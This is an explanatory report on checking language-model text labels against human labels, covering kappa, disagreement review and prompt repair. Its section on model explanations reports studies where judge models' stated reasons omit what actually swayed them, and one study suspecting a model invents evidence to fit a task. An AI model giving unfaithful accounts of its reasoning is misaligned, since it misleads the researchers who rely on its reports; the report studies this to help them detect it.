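# Why a language model disagrees with human labels: telling faulty prompts, wrong labels and model misreading apart

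## Labelling texts with a language model and checking it against people

Text annotation means labelling pieces of text from a fixed list so that researchers can count and compare what the texts contain. A political scientist might mark which speeches discuss taxes, and a hospital might mark which patient records mention a relapse. For decades people did this by hand. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of it because they can follow written instructions and label thousands of texts in an afternoon. Researchers usually check the model's labels by having people label a sample of the same texts and comparing the two sets, which rarely match completely. The right response to a mismatch depends on its cause, which may be the instructions, the human label, the model's reading or the text itself.

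### From codebook to prompt

The instructions begin as a codebook, the written definitions and rules for deciding which label an item gets. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, work through one from educational research that scores how specific a student's weekly study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0, while a goal that names the Friday tutorial and the five assigned articles scores 2. To turn this codebook into a prompt, the researcher puts the definition and scoring rules into the model's standing instructions, then sends each student's conversation as a separate request. A few lines of code make the model return 0, 1 or 2, with a sentence of reasoning if the researcher wants one.

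Experts then label a subset by hand. Their answers are the reference labels, often called gold labels, and the model's score depends on how well its labels match them. Fang and colleagues warn that even carefully made reference labels contain errors. A disagreement case is any item where the model's label differs from the reference label.

Researchers who use disagreement cases to repair a prompt need to split their labelled items into a development set and a held-out set. They study the development set to find faults and revise the prompt, and use the held-out set only to test the finished prompt. Without the split, they would be testing the prompt on the same items they had fitted it to.

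Adjudication is a fresh human decision on a disputed item, made after looking at the competing labels or the evidence for them. *Mapping online patient reviews onto a data-informed service-experience framework* used adjudication in a study of hospital reviews in the Chinese city of Wuxi. Two researchers first labelled 200 reviews independently to test whether people could apply the codebook consistently, and a third settled the disagreements they could not resolve by discussion. The model then labelled the full collection, and the team compared its labels with adjudicated human labels on a different 200 reviews.

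### Where this is done

Many examples come from the social sciences and humanities. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists projects in which models applied expert codebooks to 20,000 passages from 88 novels (looking for "acts of God"), 48,000 political texts and 3.3 million paragraphs of Chinese government policy. The codebook takes the most work. In the Chinese policy project, three experts spent three months refining theirs, labelling about 500 paragraphs a week and arguing over the differences.

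In medicine, the texts are patient records and the references come from clinicians. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two annotators answered questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, and a senior haematologist settled their differences. The haematologist also sorted the disagreements into five categories, separating slips that would not alter a clinical decision from differences that would change a patient's treatment. Likewise, in content moderation, a platform's policy is the codebook and users' posts are the items.

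Models also label the output of other models. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a judge model marked whether generated medical text gave a patient a particular diagnosis. An annotator reviewed every positive verdict based only on symptoms and reversed 890 of 1,084 (82%). The study also used labels from the judge as ground truth, and the annotator reversed 118 of 186 of those in the same review.

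### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

From here on, this report uses an invented example. A team studies an online support group for people giving up smoking. It wants to label each message yes or no, depending on whether its writer reports having smoked since quitting. Team members label 100 messages by hand, and a language model labels the same 100.

| | People: yes | People: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
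| **Model: yes** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **Model: no** | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Agreement is the share of items on which the model and the reference give the same label, here (6 + 86) / 100, or 92%. This is only two percentage points above the 90% that a program would reach by answering "no" to every message.

Cohen's kappa is agreement corrected for the matches expected by chance. With Po for the observed agreement and Pe for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is

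κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

To get Pe, suppose the two sets of labels were unrelated. People and the model each say yes 10% of the time, so both would say yes on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of messages and no on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Pe is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes kappa as the proportion of agreement left once chance agreement is excluded. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and the program that always answers "no" gets exactly 0.

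The gap between the two measures can be very wide. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one labelling task from each of 14 published political science studies and gave the same texts and codebooks to 13 models and three human coders. In four of the tasks, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. The human coders agreed with one another on more than 85% of the texts in these tasks, but their Krippendorff's alpha (a measure related to kappa that can handle more than two coders) was below 0.45.

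When a label is rare, a handful of items can change kappa a lot. If the model had caught one more of the ten messages that people marked yes, kappa in the table would have risen from 0.56 to 0.63.

### Why the score cannot settle who was wrong

The table contains eight disagreements. The model may have got all eight wrong, or a tired team member may have. The table would look the same either way, and so would kappa, because its formula gives the same result when the model's labels and the human labels are swapped. Nakamura and colleagues make the general point that a comparison with human labels cannot show whether the model is wrong, the human label is wrong, or the text supports more than one reading.

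*Enhancing Detection of Message Intents in a Mobile Health Smoking-Cessation Intervention* (Rahman, Pechmann and Harris, 2026) describes a real project similar to the invented one. Trained assistants sorted messages from quit-smoking support groups into 25 categories. Two assistants labelled each message, with a very high kappa of 0.93, and an expert resolved their differences. The team then trained a small open model, Meta's Llama-3 8B, on these labels. On test messages, after the team had thinned out the dominant off-topic category, the model and the human labels disagreed 15% of the time. A domain expert reviewed those disagreements and found that only the model was right in 39% of them, only the human label was right in 55%, and both were wrong in 6%, which was possible because there were more than two categories. So more than a third of the model's apparent errors were mistakes in the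 human labels, even though the annotators had agreed with each other almost perfectly. These percentages rest on one expert's judgement, and the expert reviewed only disagreements, so any mistakes that the model and the assistants shared stayed in the data.

In the study-goal example, by contrast, Fang and colleagues got a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.222 on ten conversations, a poor result that could have come from a bad prompt or from bad reference labels. When they read the seven mismatches, they found that the model had scored the goal higher than the experts every time. Its explanation for one score described the goal as "specific, measurable, and actionable", although the task concerned specificity alone. They concluded that the prompt had not defined specificity tightly enough, but they note that they had not assessed the experts' labels.

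### Three causes and the ambiguous case

Four messages from the invented support group show the possibilities.

A wording failure is a disagreement caused by a prompt that leaves out, blurs or misstates the rule the researchers meant. Suppose a prompt asks whether the writer has "smoked a cigarette", and the text is "Had two puffs last night." The reference label is yes because the team meant any smoking at all, but the model answers no. Two puffs are not a cigarette, so the model's answer fits the prompt it received. The remedy is to rewrite the prompt to state the intended rule, for instance "any smoking, even one puff". This mistake is easy to make. For example, the codebook that Rahman and colleagues used defines the label "fail" as "Admits to smoking a cigarette".

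For the message "Day 12, still haven't touched one", the reference label is yes and the model answered no. The yes is clearly wrong, and whoever gave it probably clicked the wrong box. A label error is a disagreement caused by a reference label that is wrong under the rule the researchers meant. The remedy is to correct the label after adjudication and leave the prompt unchanged. A label can look reasonable and still be wrong under that rule. In the real smoking project, a message that confessed to a lapse and also named a new quit date belonged under "fail", because the team wanted its chatbot to help with the lapse first. An assistant who labelled it "quitdate" had understood the message but broken the rule.

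A misreading is a disagreement caused by the model getting a text's meaning or context wrong even though the rule was stated clearly. For example, one post reads, "My brother bet I'd cave by Friday. He owes me ten bucks." The reference label for smoking is no, but the model answered yes. The brother owes the money, so he lost the bet and the writer did not cave. The model failed to make that inference. A worked example, more of the surrounding conversation or a more capable model can help with such errors, but a sharper definition of smoking would not.

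An item is ambiguous when the text and the labelling rule together support more than one label. For example, someone who writes "Slipped again, ugh." in a quit-smoking group has probably smoked, but people also slip by buying a pack or leaving off the nicotine patch, and the rule doesn't define "slipped". The remedy is to accept either label or add a rule that settles all such messages, and in the meantime to count neither the model nor the human labeller as wrong. Some texts divide readers far more than others, so researchers also measure ambiguity.

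Wording failures and ambiguous cases are harder to tell apart than the examples suggest. Suppose the team had agreed that "slipped" means smoked but forgot to write it down. "Slipped again, ugh" would then be a wording failure. If the team never discussed it, the prompt didn't misstate any intended rule, and the message is ambiguous until someone decides on one. The message, the prompt and both labels are identical in the two situations, so only the researchers can say which one applies, based on what they had in mind.

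### Sorting disagreements before language models

Annotation projects were sorting disagreements between people by cause long before anyone prompted a model to label text. For *CoMAGC*, Lee, Shim and colleagues (2013) had annotators label 821 mentions of changes in gene activity in the abstracts of cancer papers. They traced the annotators' disagreements to simple mistakes, subjective readings of sentences, an unrefined annotation scheme, and the use of background knowledge and inference.

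According to one sentence in their collection, a gene makes prostate cancer cells more sensitive to apoptosis, a form of cell death. Two annotators disagreed about whether the cells became less cancerous. One said the question had no answer because a dead cell is no longer there, and the other replied that a cancer cell is still a cancer cell however sensitive it becomes. The disagreement came from the scheme, which had not defined what counted as a change, rather than from carelessness. After the team refined the definitions, kappa on that question rose from 0.34 in a pilot of 43 items to 0.71 in the next round. The team also added instructions on which inferences annotators could draw. By the last round, 93% of the remaining disagreements on the question were simple errors.

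Disagreements over subjective readings were harder to resolve. An annotator with a biology background took "correlated" to imply a cause, while a colleague from language processing took it literally. The guidelines never addressed this difference, and agreement on causality did not significantly improve.

These categories only partly match the ones above. An unrefined scheme corresponds to a wording failure, or to ambiguity that a new rule can remove. But "simple mistakes" covered both misclicks and misunderstood sentences, so human misreadings had no category of their own.

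Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues (2018), in *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT*, had a much harder task to examine. SNOMED CT is a medical vocabulary of about 300,000 codes. Two annotators coded 20 snippets of clinical text, which came to 231 separate phrases, and two coding experts then made a reference version. Both annotators matched the reference on only 50 phrases. On 17 others they agreed with each other and differed from the experts. The researchers assigned the disagreements to five categories, with some phrases in more than one:

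- human issues, such as carelessness or missing medical knowledge (156)
- gaps in the annotation guidelines (38)
- ontology issues, meaning the way SNOMED CT itself divides up concepts (22)
- interface terms, where different codes have confusingly similar names (22)
- language issues, such as words left out of a sentence (9)

In one of the ontology cases, the two annotators coded "Former smoker" differently but meant nearly the same thing. One chose the code for ex-smoker, and the other combined "smoker" with "in the past". The large first category, "human issues", is somewhat suspect because the annotators took no part in the analysis. The researchers had to infer why each had chosen a code, and they write that they could not divide the category any further without more guesswork.

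The same practice of studying mismatches carried over to language models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (August 2023) describes a loop for revising moderation policies with GPT-4, then the company's leading model. Policy experts label a small set of examples. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. The experts then examine the discrepancies, ask GPT-4 to explain its labels, and clarify any ambiguous definitions in the policy. They repeat GPT-4's labelling and their own review until they are satisfied. OpenAI wrote that this cut policy development from months to hours. According to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*, the company found that the method performed worse than experienced moderators but better than lightly trained ones.

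The loop is still recognisable in current work, but its only remedy for a discrepancy is to clarify the policy. The published steps never have the experts correct their own labels. An expert who had wrongly marked "Day 12, still haven't touched one" as a relapse could follow every step and end up rewriting a policy that was already clear.

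## Reviewing disagreement cases one by one

A review that can end in correcting the label or changing nothing needs more steps than OpenAI's loop. Before anyone edits the prompt, a reviewer has to decide which label the disputed text supports and whether the written rule covers the case.

### From mismatch to repair

Matching the model's labels to the annotator's is trivial when every message gets one yes or no. It is harder when they mark phrases in a text, because they may mark slightly different words. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) handles this for disease names by pairing a phrase marked by the model with one marked by the annotator if the two overlap by at least one character. Researchers can then tell a phrase with the wrong label from one with the right label but the wrong boundaries, and list separately the phrases that only the model or only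 the annotator marked.

The same method groups the mismatches by the labels that people and the model gave, and starts with the largest group. In the smoking table, the four messages that people marked yes and the model marked no form one group, and the four that people marked no and the model marked yes form another. One narrow definition might explain the whole first group but none of the second.

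A team can read every disagreement if there are only eight, but has to sample if there are thousands. Fang and colleagues suggest setting aside 10 to 20% of the labelled items for this reading, which leaves the rest for comparing and testing prompts.

For each case, the reviewer can follow a fixed order:

1. Hide both labels. Read the text in its context, decide which label it supports under the rule the team meant, and note the words that decide it. If it supports more than one, it is an ambiguous case.
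2. Read the prompt literally, as an outsider would, and write down the label it leads to.
3. Uncover the labels. If the reference differs from the label in step 1, it is a label error.
4. If the reference is right but the prompt leads elsewhere, it is a wording failure. If the prompt leads to the right label and the model still missed it, it is a misreading.
5. Record how much the mistake matters and what kind of text produced it, then choose the repair.
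6. Save the old and new versions of the prompt and the labels, and run the model again on the whole development set.

Here are the four smoking messages again, with the prompt that asks whether the writer has "smoked a cigarette".

| Message | Text supports | Prompt leads to | Reference | Model | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Had two puffs last night." | yes | no | yes | no | wording failure |
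| "Day 12, still haven't touched one" | no | no | yes | no | label error |
| "My brother bet I'd cave by Friday. He owes me ten bucks." | no | no | no | yes | misreading |
| "Slipped again, ugh." | yes or no | unclear | yes | no | ambiguous case |

In three of the four rows, the reference is yes and the model's answer is no, and each mismatch has a different cause. Sorting mismatches by their labels helps organise the reading, but finding the cause still requires reading each case.

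The order of the steps matters most at the start. A reviewer who read the prompt first would see that "no" is the correct answer under its wording for someone who took two puffs, and might change the reference label to match. That change would raise agreement but leave out a relapse the team wanted to count.

When there are more than two possible labels, the human label and the model's label can both be wrong, so a reviewer who finds an error in the human label still has to take the model's label through step 4.

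How much a mistake matters depends on what the labels are for. If the support group has a chatbot that offers help after a lapse, missing the two puffs leaves someone without help, while wrongly flagging the writer who won the bet sends one unneeded message. Noting the kind of text ("joke", "less than a whole cigarette") makes similar cases easier to find.

Fang and colleagues recommend keeping both the original and the revised label wherever a correction is uncertain, with the reason for the change. They also log the date, prompt version and agreement score of every run. These records matter because a new rule can change the right answer even for items where the model's label matched the reference. Suppose the smoking team decides that vaping counts. If a message about vaping was labelled "no" by both the model and the reference, both labels are now wrong, and a reviewer who reads only disagreements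 will miss it.

In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label emails from the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees open-source software projects. In the emails, members judged whether new projects had succeeded. The six labels included compliance with the foundation's policies and the quality of a project's mentors. For each label, one of the researchers then read 60 emails that the model had marked positive. The model had wrongly marked between 8% and 53% of them, depending on the label.

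In many of the mistakes, the writer was arguing about whether a criterion should count at all, and the model had treated this as a judgement of the project. The problem lay mainly in the team's own codebook, which had never made this distinction clear enough, rather than in the model's reading. The team noticed this only because it read many similar cases together. It tightened the rules for human coders, corrected some of the reference labels and changed the instructions to the model.

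One round of repairs may not change much. In *MedError*, a framework for analysing errors in clinical text, researchers worked first on the items the model had missed and then on its false alarms. Each phase improved the scores only slightly.

### Six rounds on kidney pathology reports

The kidney cancer programme at UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Dallas, had thousands of free-text pathology reports and needed a table of the tumour type, surgical procedure, body part and immunohistochemistry results they contained. Immunohistochemistry is a set of staining tests that show which proteins the tumour cells contain. Hein, Christie and colleagues published the project in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 as *Iterative refinement and goal articulation to optimize large language models for clinical information extraction*. Its preprint, *Prompts to Table*, gives the main figures, and David Hein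 describes the team's reasoning in *Clinical NLP as a Socratic Seminar* (2025).

The team ran GPT-4o on a development set of 152 reports and compared the output with human reference annotations. It classified every discrepancy by source, severity and context. The source was the model, the annotation, or the instructions and the table's design (the "schema"). The severity was major if the difference was clinically significant and minor otherwise. The context was the kind of difficulty involved, such as a patient's medical history getting mixed in with current findings. The team then revised the instructions and repeated the process, for six rounds in all.

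Severity was important in this scheme because a program that checks for exact matches counts every mismatch as one error. It treats "positive, diffusely" against "diffuse positive" the same as "negative" against "positive", although only the second mismatch could mislead a doctor.

The three sources correspond roughly to misreading, label error and wording failure. Ambiguous cases had no separate category, although the team met many of them. For example, a report might describe the removal of a kidney (a nephrectomy) but call the specimen a "resection", or give a protein called BAP-1 as both "Positive" and "Intact". In each case, it is unclear which term belongs in the table. Hein writes that much of the refinement consisted of the team arguing over what the right answer should be. Until they agreed on one, there was no intended rule for the instructions to misstate.

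The team added an instruction to focus on the current specimen and not on past medical history. The model followed it too literally and ignored everything in a report's history section, even when that history bore directly on how to interpret the specimen. The team called this "malicious compliance", but by the order above it is an ordinary wording failure that the team introduced during its own revisions. A repair can break items that were fine before, so a rerun should cover the whole development set.

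Disagreements over the phrase "consistent with" are harder to classify. A pathologist who writes "consistent with clear cell RCC" (a common kidney cancer) is making a diagnosis, but the phrase is more tentative in everyday English, and the model read it that way. The team's pathologist explained the convention, and adding it to the prompt fixed the problem. The error still fits the definition of a misreading. The rule for recording diagnoses was clear enough and the model got the report's meaning wrong, so a successful prompt edit doesn't always indicate a wording failure.

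Some problems remained after all the prompting. The worst reports were consultations on specimens from other hospitals. Some of these reports clearly identified the specimen for only some of the staining tests. The other hospital might also call a specimen "Specimen B" when UT Southwestern called it "Specimen A", and nothing in the report linked the two names.

The word "diffusely", which the model was supposed to shorten to "diffuse", caused 15 of the 28 formatting discrepancies left in the final round. The team found that GPT-4o splits the word into three pieces after a line break and two after a space, and suspected that this made the model inconsistent. That is only a guess, but a clearer definition of "diffuse" probably wouldn't have helped.

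After the sixth round, the model still made major errors on 14 of the 1,413 entities (separate pieces of information) in the reports, or 0.99%. This rate is very low, but the team measured it on the same 152 reports it had used to revise the instructions. The team had also revised the reference annotations several times as its idea of the task changed. Hein says a score against such a reference measures something different from a score against an independent one.

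A check on other reports gives firmer evidence. The team ran the finished pipeline on 3,520 reports and, for 2,297 of them, compared the output with structured templates that already held some of the same information. The model's average F1 score was 0.99 for identifying six kidney tumour subtypes and 0.97 for detecting metastasis. F1 combines missed items and false alarms into one number, and a perfect score is 1. These scores don't cover the staining results, which had caused much of the trouble. The team then moved on to 53 public breast cancer reports, where it needed three more rounds of revision and reached 89% agreement with the existing data.

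### Reviewing only some of the cases

Hein's team sorted every discrepancy. Other teams read only some of them, which limits the causes they can find.

Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026), in *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, had GPT-5.2 read 100 neurologists' notes and mark whether each patient had any of 17 problems, such as weakness, falls or tremor. That made 1,700 yes-or-no decisions. The model differed from the reference on 105 of them. In 83 it reported a problem that was absent from the reference, and in 22 it missed one. The researchers reviewed the 83 and sorted them as follows:

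- The model was probably right (45). It marked weakness and spasticity, for example, for a patient with "Spastic paraparesis", a stiff weakness of the legs.
- It overlooked a negation, or a symptom that had gone away (16), as when it marked ataxia, a loss of coordination, on the strength of "No ataxia".
- It drew a weak inference (12), such as a psychiatric problem from "On waiting list for therapist".
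- It treated a past condition as a current one (6), as with "Depression in past".
- It inferred a symptom from a drug (4), such as spasticity from "Baclofen prescribed".

These categories describe what went wrong but don't always give the cause. Taking "No ataxia" as a sign of ataxia is plainly a misreading. In the baclofen cases, inferring spasticity is sensible unless the instructions forbid it, because baclofen is a standard treatment for spasticity. Hier and colleagues suggest that future prompts could explicitly prohibit inferring symptoms from medication alone, which in effect treats these four cases as failures of the prompt's wording.

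The researchers did not change the reference or recalculate any scores, so agreement stayed at 1,595 of 1,700 decisions, or 93.8%. Accepting all 45 probable omissions as label errors would have raised it to 96.5%. Leaving the reference unchanged was the cautious choice, since a review of the model's extra findings can only produce corrections in the model's favour. The researchers also did not review the 22 misses, because the model quoted supporting passages only for the problems it reported. The causes of those misses are unknown. A reviewer could have found them by reading the notes, but this takes much longer without a quotation to start from.

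Another approach is to relabel a sample that mixes disagreements with agreements. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) did this for the language-learning company Duolingo, which wants the sentences in its app to suit the characters who speak them. For example, a child character should not say "My wife is smart." The team had about 195,000 short texts with unreliable labels for the speaker's age, sex, diet and other traits. They compared a large part of these labels with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and sampled roughly two disagreements for every agreement. Trained annotators then relabelled the whole sample using a more detailed guideline.

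Many labels changed. Cohen's kappa between the old and new labels was 0.80 for "elderly" but only 0.12 for "child". Some of the changes came from the new guideline rather than from careless labeling in the first round. For example, "This is a vegetarian restaurant" used to count as evidence that the speaker was vegetarian, but under the new guideline it does not.

A sample with so many disputed items is much harder than the company's usual texts, so a model's score on it is a poor measure of everyday performance. The best of four models got an F1 of 0.44 for "child" on this sample, while scores passed 0.7 on the larger set from which the team drew it. Gao and colleagues also note that the test is circular, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's disagreements determined which items went into the sample and the team later tested the same model on it.

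The agreements in such a sample are still worth reviewing. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed only the items on which two OpenAI models differed from the annotators, and found that some of the mistakes were the annotators'. It acknowledges that it's unknown how often a model and an annotator made the same mistake, and speculates that this is very rare. Reading even 50 agreements would have given a rough estimate.

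### Hiding the model's answer

The reviewer in step 1 works without seeing the labels because a plausible suggestion changes what people decide. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) with 410 crowdworkers, who labelled themes in excerpts from community conversations. One set of 200 excerpts came from discussions in New York about vaccines and health during the pandemic. Five people labelled each excerpt with no help. In other conditions, five different people saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, either as text or already highlighted on screen.

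The suggestions did not make people faster, but they made them more confident and shifted their labels strongly towards the model's. When the researchers used the assisted labels as the reference, the models' measured performance rose significantly, although the models' own labels had not changed. Carelessness doesn't obviously explain the shift in people's labels, because people with suggestions did not fail test questions with clear answers significantly more often than people without them.

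The task was subjective, and agreement among unassisted workers was only low or medium, so a suggestion could easily influence their answers. A trained reviewer reading "Day 12, still haven't touched one" would probably be harder to sway. The effect should be greatest for messages like "Slipped again, ugh", where a reviewer who sees the model's "no" may convince themselves that "no" is right and never record that the message was ambiguous.

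The same risk applies when people make the reference labels. Fang and colleagues list having a strong model draft the labels and people verify them as one way to save time. If the verifiers tend to accept the draft, some of the model's mistakes end up in the reference, where they count as correct answers and never show up as disagreements. Fang and colleagues recommend drafting with a different model from the one under test. This removes the most direct form of the problem, but two models can still share a mistake.

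To keep the review independent, annotators at Duolingo made their decisions before seeing the model's output. A senior expert then looked at selected disagreements, and if a case remained unclear, the annotator's label stood. For the same purpose, He et al. hid the reason for choosing each item. They picked 120 passages of dialogue, ten for each of 12 labels, and shuffled them so that the experts could not guess which label a passage was meant to test. The experts had to write down a reason for every label, and any new rule in the codebook had to be based on those reasons.

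Hiding the model's answer also has a drawback, since that answer sometimes reflects words that a tired reader skipped. *When Models Disagree* (2026) addresses this by splitting the labelling into two stages. An annotator first labelled 40 public comments without help and copied out a short piece of evidence for each. The annotator then saw the labels that four models had proposed, with quotations, and could keep the first label, switch to one of the models' labels or write a new one. Recording both decisions lets anyone check how often the annotator switched after seeing the models' labels, and whether the quotations justified the change.

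By this standard, the review of the multiple sclerosis notes is weaker than it looks. The reviewers knew that the model's answer was yes in all 83 cases, and they could see the quotation supporting it. They might not have judged some of the 45 findings "likely valid" if they had read the notes blind.

An earlier label can also sway a model used in place of a human reviewer. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave models items to judge along with an earlier judgement, presented only as background information. On a set of industry data with human labels, a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of the corrections the models would otherwise have made and turned about 10% of their correct judgements into wrong ones.

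A second human reviewer can show how much of the difficulty lies in the task. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a model labelled how chatbots respond when users contradict them, and an expert labelled 320 of the same responses. On one of the labels, kappa between the model and the expert was only 0.52. A second expert then labelled 100 of those responses without seeing either set of labels, and kappa between the two experts was 0.54. Without the second expert, the team might have blamed the model for struggling with a distinction that people also found hard. The model and the experts may still have had trouble with different responses, so someone would still have to read the cases.

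The choice of second reviewer also matters. In the multiple sclerosis study, a pre-medical student and a senior neurologist made the original labels, and the neurologist then settled their 165 disagreements alone. Hier and colleagues say that an independent committee would have been better. The neurologist did, however, side with the student in 72 of the 165 cases.

Reviewers who agree that something is wrong may still disagree about the type of error. For *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a collection of step-by-step reasoning about sound recordings, two people independently checked a sample. They agreed on where the errors were more than 95% of the time and on the type of error more than 85% of the time. These were relatively easy examples, on which two models had already agreed. The gap between the two rates could well be larger for disputed items, so a team that relies on the causes it assigns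 should have two people independently assign causes for some of the cases.

### What the model's explanation is worth

Most models will give a reason for a label if the prompt asks for one. That reason often looks like a direct explanation of the disagreement, and sometimes it is a very good clue. In the study-goal example, one such reason led Fang and colleagues to suspect a loose definition of specificity. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.222 to 0.894 after several rounds of revision, which fits their suspicion, though they changed more than one thing. Hein also found the model's reasoning often more useful than its final answer, because it showed how the model was interpreting an instruction differently from what the team intended.

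An even clearer case comes from Duolingo, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly in one test of the label "serious". Its explanations showed that in 76% of cases it was discussing the worked example in the prompt instead of the sentence it was supposed to label. From the labels alone, the errors would have looked like a poor grasp of what counts as serious.

But a model's stated reason can leave out what actually changed its answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) had five open models judge which of two summaries was better, both written by the same language model. It then told the judges that one summary came from a language model and the other from a different type of system. With an ordinary prompt, this false information alone moved between 29% and 51% of the judges' probability towards the summary that the label favoured. One alternative prompt made the effect stronger in all five models.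 If a judge had defended its choice by praising the summary's clarity, that reason would not have explained the change. The figures may not carry over to applying a codebook, which is a different task, but the risk does, because a labelling prompt also contains examples, label names and other details that can sway a model without appearing in its explanation.

A quotation from the text is safer evidence than the model's stated reason because the reviewer can look it up. If a model quotes "No ataxia" to support the label ataxia, the quotation doesn't support the label, whatever the model's reasoning was. In Dunivin and colleagues' audit, the reviewer had to decide whether a label was valid from the email and the definition alone, and could use the model's reasons only to find the relevant passage and to classify the error afterwards. They concede that some anchoring probably remained, because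 the reviewer read the reasons during the audit. Hiding the explanation until step 4 would reduce anchoring further.

The reviewer can then test the explanation. Suppose the model's explanation for answering no to the two puffs is that the writer did not smoke a whole cigarette. The team changes "smoked a cigarette" to "any smoking, even one puff", leaves the rest of the prompt alone and runs it again. If the answer changes to yes, and the same happens with "took a drag off Dave's", the wording was probably at fault. If the answer is still no, the explanation was wrong or incomplete, and the team should look for a misreading. Running the old prompt a few more times first helps show whether the edit caused the change, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs.

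## When the prompt is at fault

Some prompts state the wrong rule, such as asking about "a cigarette" when the team means any smoking. Changing a few words fixes this. Other prompts leave out a rule or use a term that the model applies more broadly than the team does. Sometimes the codebook is at fault because the team never decided what it wanted to count.

### How the wording goes wrong

The simplest fault in a prompt is a missing rule. *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* describes a project that used a language model to collect data from breast cancer records, including whether each tumour was positive for a protein called HER2. A laboratory score of 2+ is borderline and needs a second test to settle it. Cancer doctors already know this, but the rule was missing from the prompt until the researchers reviewed the model's early errors and added it.

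Models often follow a rule that the prompt leaves out, which hides the omission. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *What Prompts Don't Say* that models met unstated requirements 41.1% of the time. But prompts that left requirements out were twice as likely to get worse when the model or the wording changed, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. A team may therefore see the effect of a missing rule only after switching models, and blame the new model for it.

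A term can also have a narrower meaning for specialists than for everyone else. In *Integrating GPT-4o Into Data Mining in Neurosurgery*, Sales, Beck and Grauvogel (2026) had GPT-4o fill in a table from the records of ten patients operated on for a benign tumour on the nerve for hearing and balance. One column recorded whether there had been an "intraoperative complication". The model answered yes for five patients because they had a facial palsy, and the surgeons counted all five answers as wrong. When they changed the term to "intraoperative damage to major vascular or neural structures", the model got all ten right. Another column was meant to record new deficits after surgery, but the prompt used only the term "Postoperative deficits", so the model included problems that patients had before surgery. Telling the model to exclude these raised the score from five out of ten to nine.

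Some texts fit two labels, so the prompt has to specify which one takes priority. Rahman and colleagues trained their assistants to choose "cravings" over "smokefree" for someone who had quit but was craving a cigarette, so that the chatbot would help with the craving. When the team first tried its model without training it on labelled messages, they gave it only the category definitions, which did not include these priorities. The definitions therefore gave the model no basis for choosing between the two labels for a message like "Day 5 smoke-free and climbing the walls." The model did badly for other reasons too, so it's unclear how many of its errors came from the missing priorities.

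A similar gap may explain the model's extra labels in *Deductively coding psychosocial autopsy interview data*, a study of interviews about people who had died by suicide. When a passage described preparations for the suicide, the researchers often gave it only the code for preparation. They suspect that they were weighing the codes against each other while the model judged each code separately. They also consider that the model may be inventing evidence to conform with the task. Telling the model to choose only the best-fitting code would help if the first explanation is right, but would probably do little if the model is inventing evidence.

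A set of labels may require finer distinctions than the written rules can support. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the model chose among four labels for what happened to a chatbot's claim after a user disputed it. On responses where both experts had chosen the same label, the model matched them 44.9% of the time. Merging the four labels into two, one for keeping the claim and one for dropping it, raised agreement to 85.2%. Part of the rise is automatic, because merging two labels erases every disagreement between them. Still, a team that only needs to know whether the chatbot dropped its claim should ask the model that simpler question.

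The opposite problem is a prompt that doesn't specify how much detail to give. In *From archive to resource*, Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues (2026) used models to extract information from old animal-testing reports at the drug companies Bayer and Roche. Their early prompts didn't specify how much detail to give about blood tests and instruments, and the model based its answers on the wrong parts of the reports.

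An instruction can also cover more than its writer intended. Hein's team told the model to disregard past medical history, and the model also ignored relevant findings. The smoking team could easily make the same mistake by telling the model to "ignore smoking by other people." The instruction is meant to keep a brother's cigarettes out of the count, but a model might also use it to dismiss "My sister lit up and I joined her."

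The hardest gaps to spot in a prompt are things that coders all know but have never written down. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, found that research assistants who had helped write a set of guidelines reached an average kappa of 0.61 with each other, while others working from the same guidelines reached only 0.23. Like the second group, a model has to apply guidelines without having helped write them.

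### An unclear codebook or a badly written prompt

Suppose the smoking team's codebook says "any smoking since quitting, even one puff", and whoever wrote the prompt shortened this to "smoked a cigarette". The codebook is clear, so anyone on the team can fix the prompt by restoring the missing words. But if the codebook itself says "smoked a cigarette", human labellers may disagree about whether the two puffs count, and copying the codebook into the prompt gives the model the same ambiguity. The researchers then have to decide what they want to count before they can fix the prompt.

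That decision isn't obvious, because studies define quitting in different ways. *The Stop-Tabac smartphone application for smoking cessation*, the plan for a trial of a quit-smoking app, uses two definitions of success. One allows no puff of tobacco in the past four weeks. The other, the Russell Standard, allows up to five cigarettes after the quit date, provided that none were in the past seven days. In *Adherence to mHealth quit smoking application ‘stopcoach’*, the check at four weeks allowed no puffs in the previous two weeks, while the check at one year allowed up to five cigarettes. Someone who took two puffs last night fails the strictest of these definitions but could pass the most lenient. The smoking team has to decide which definition suits its research, because careful prompt writing can't settle that.

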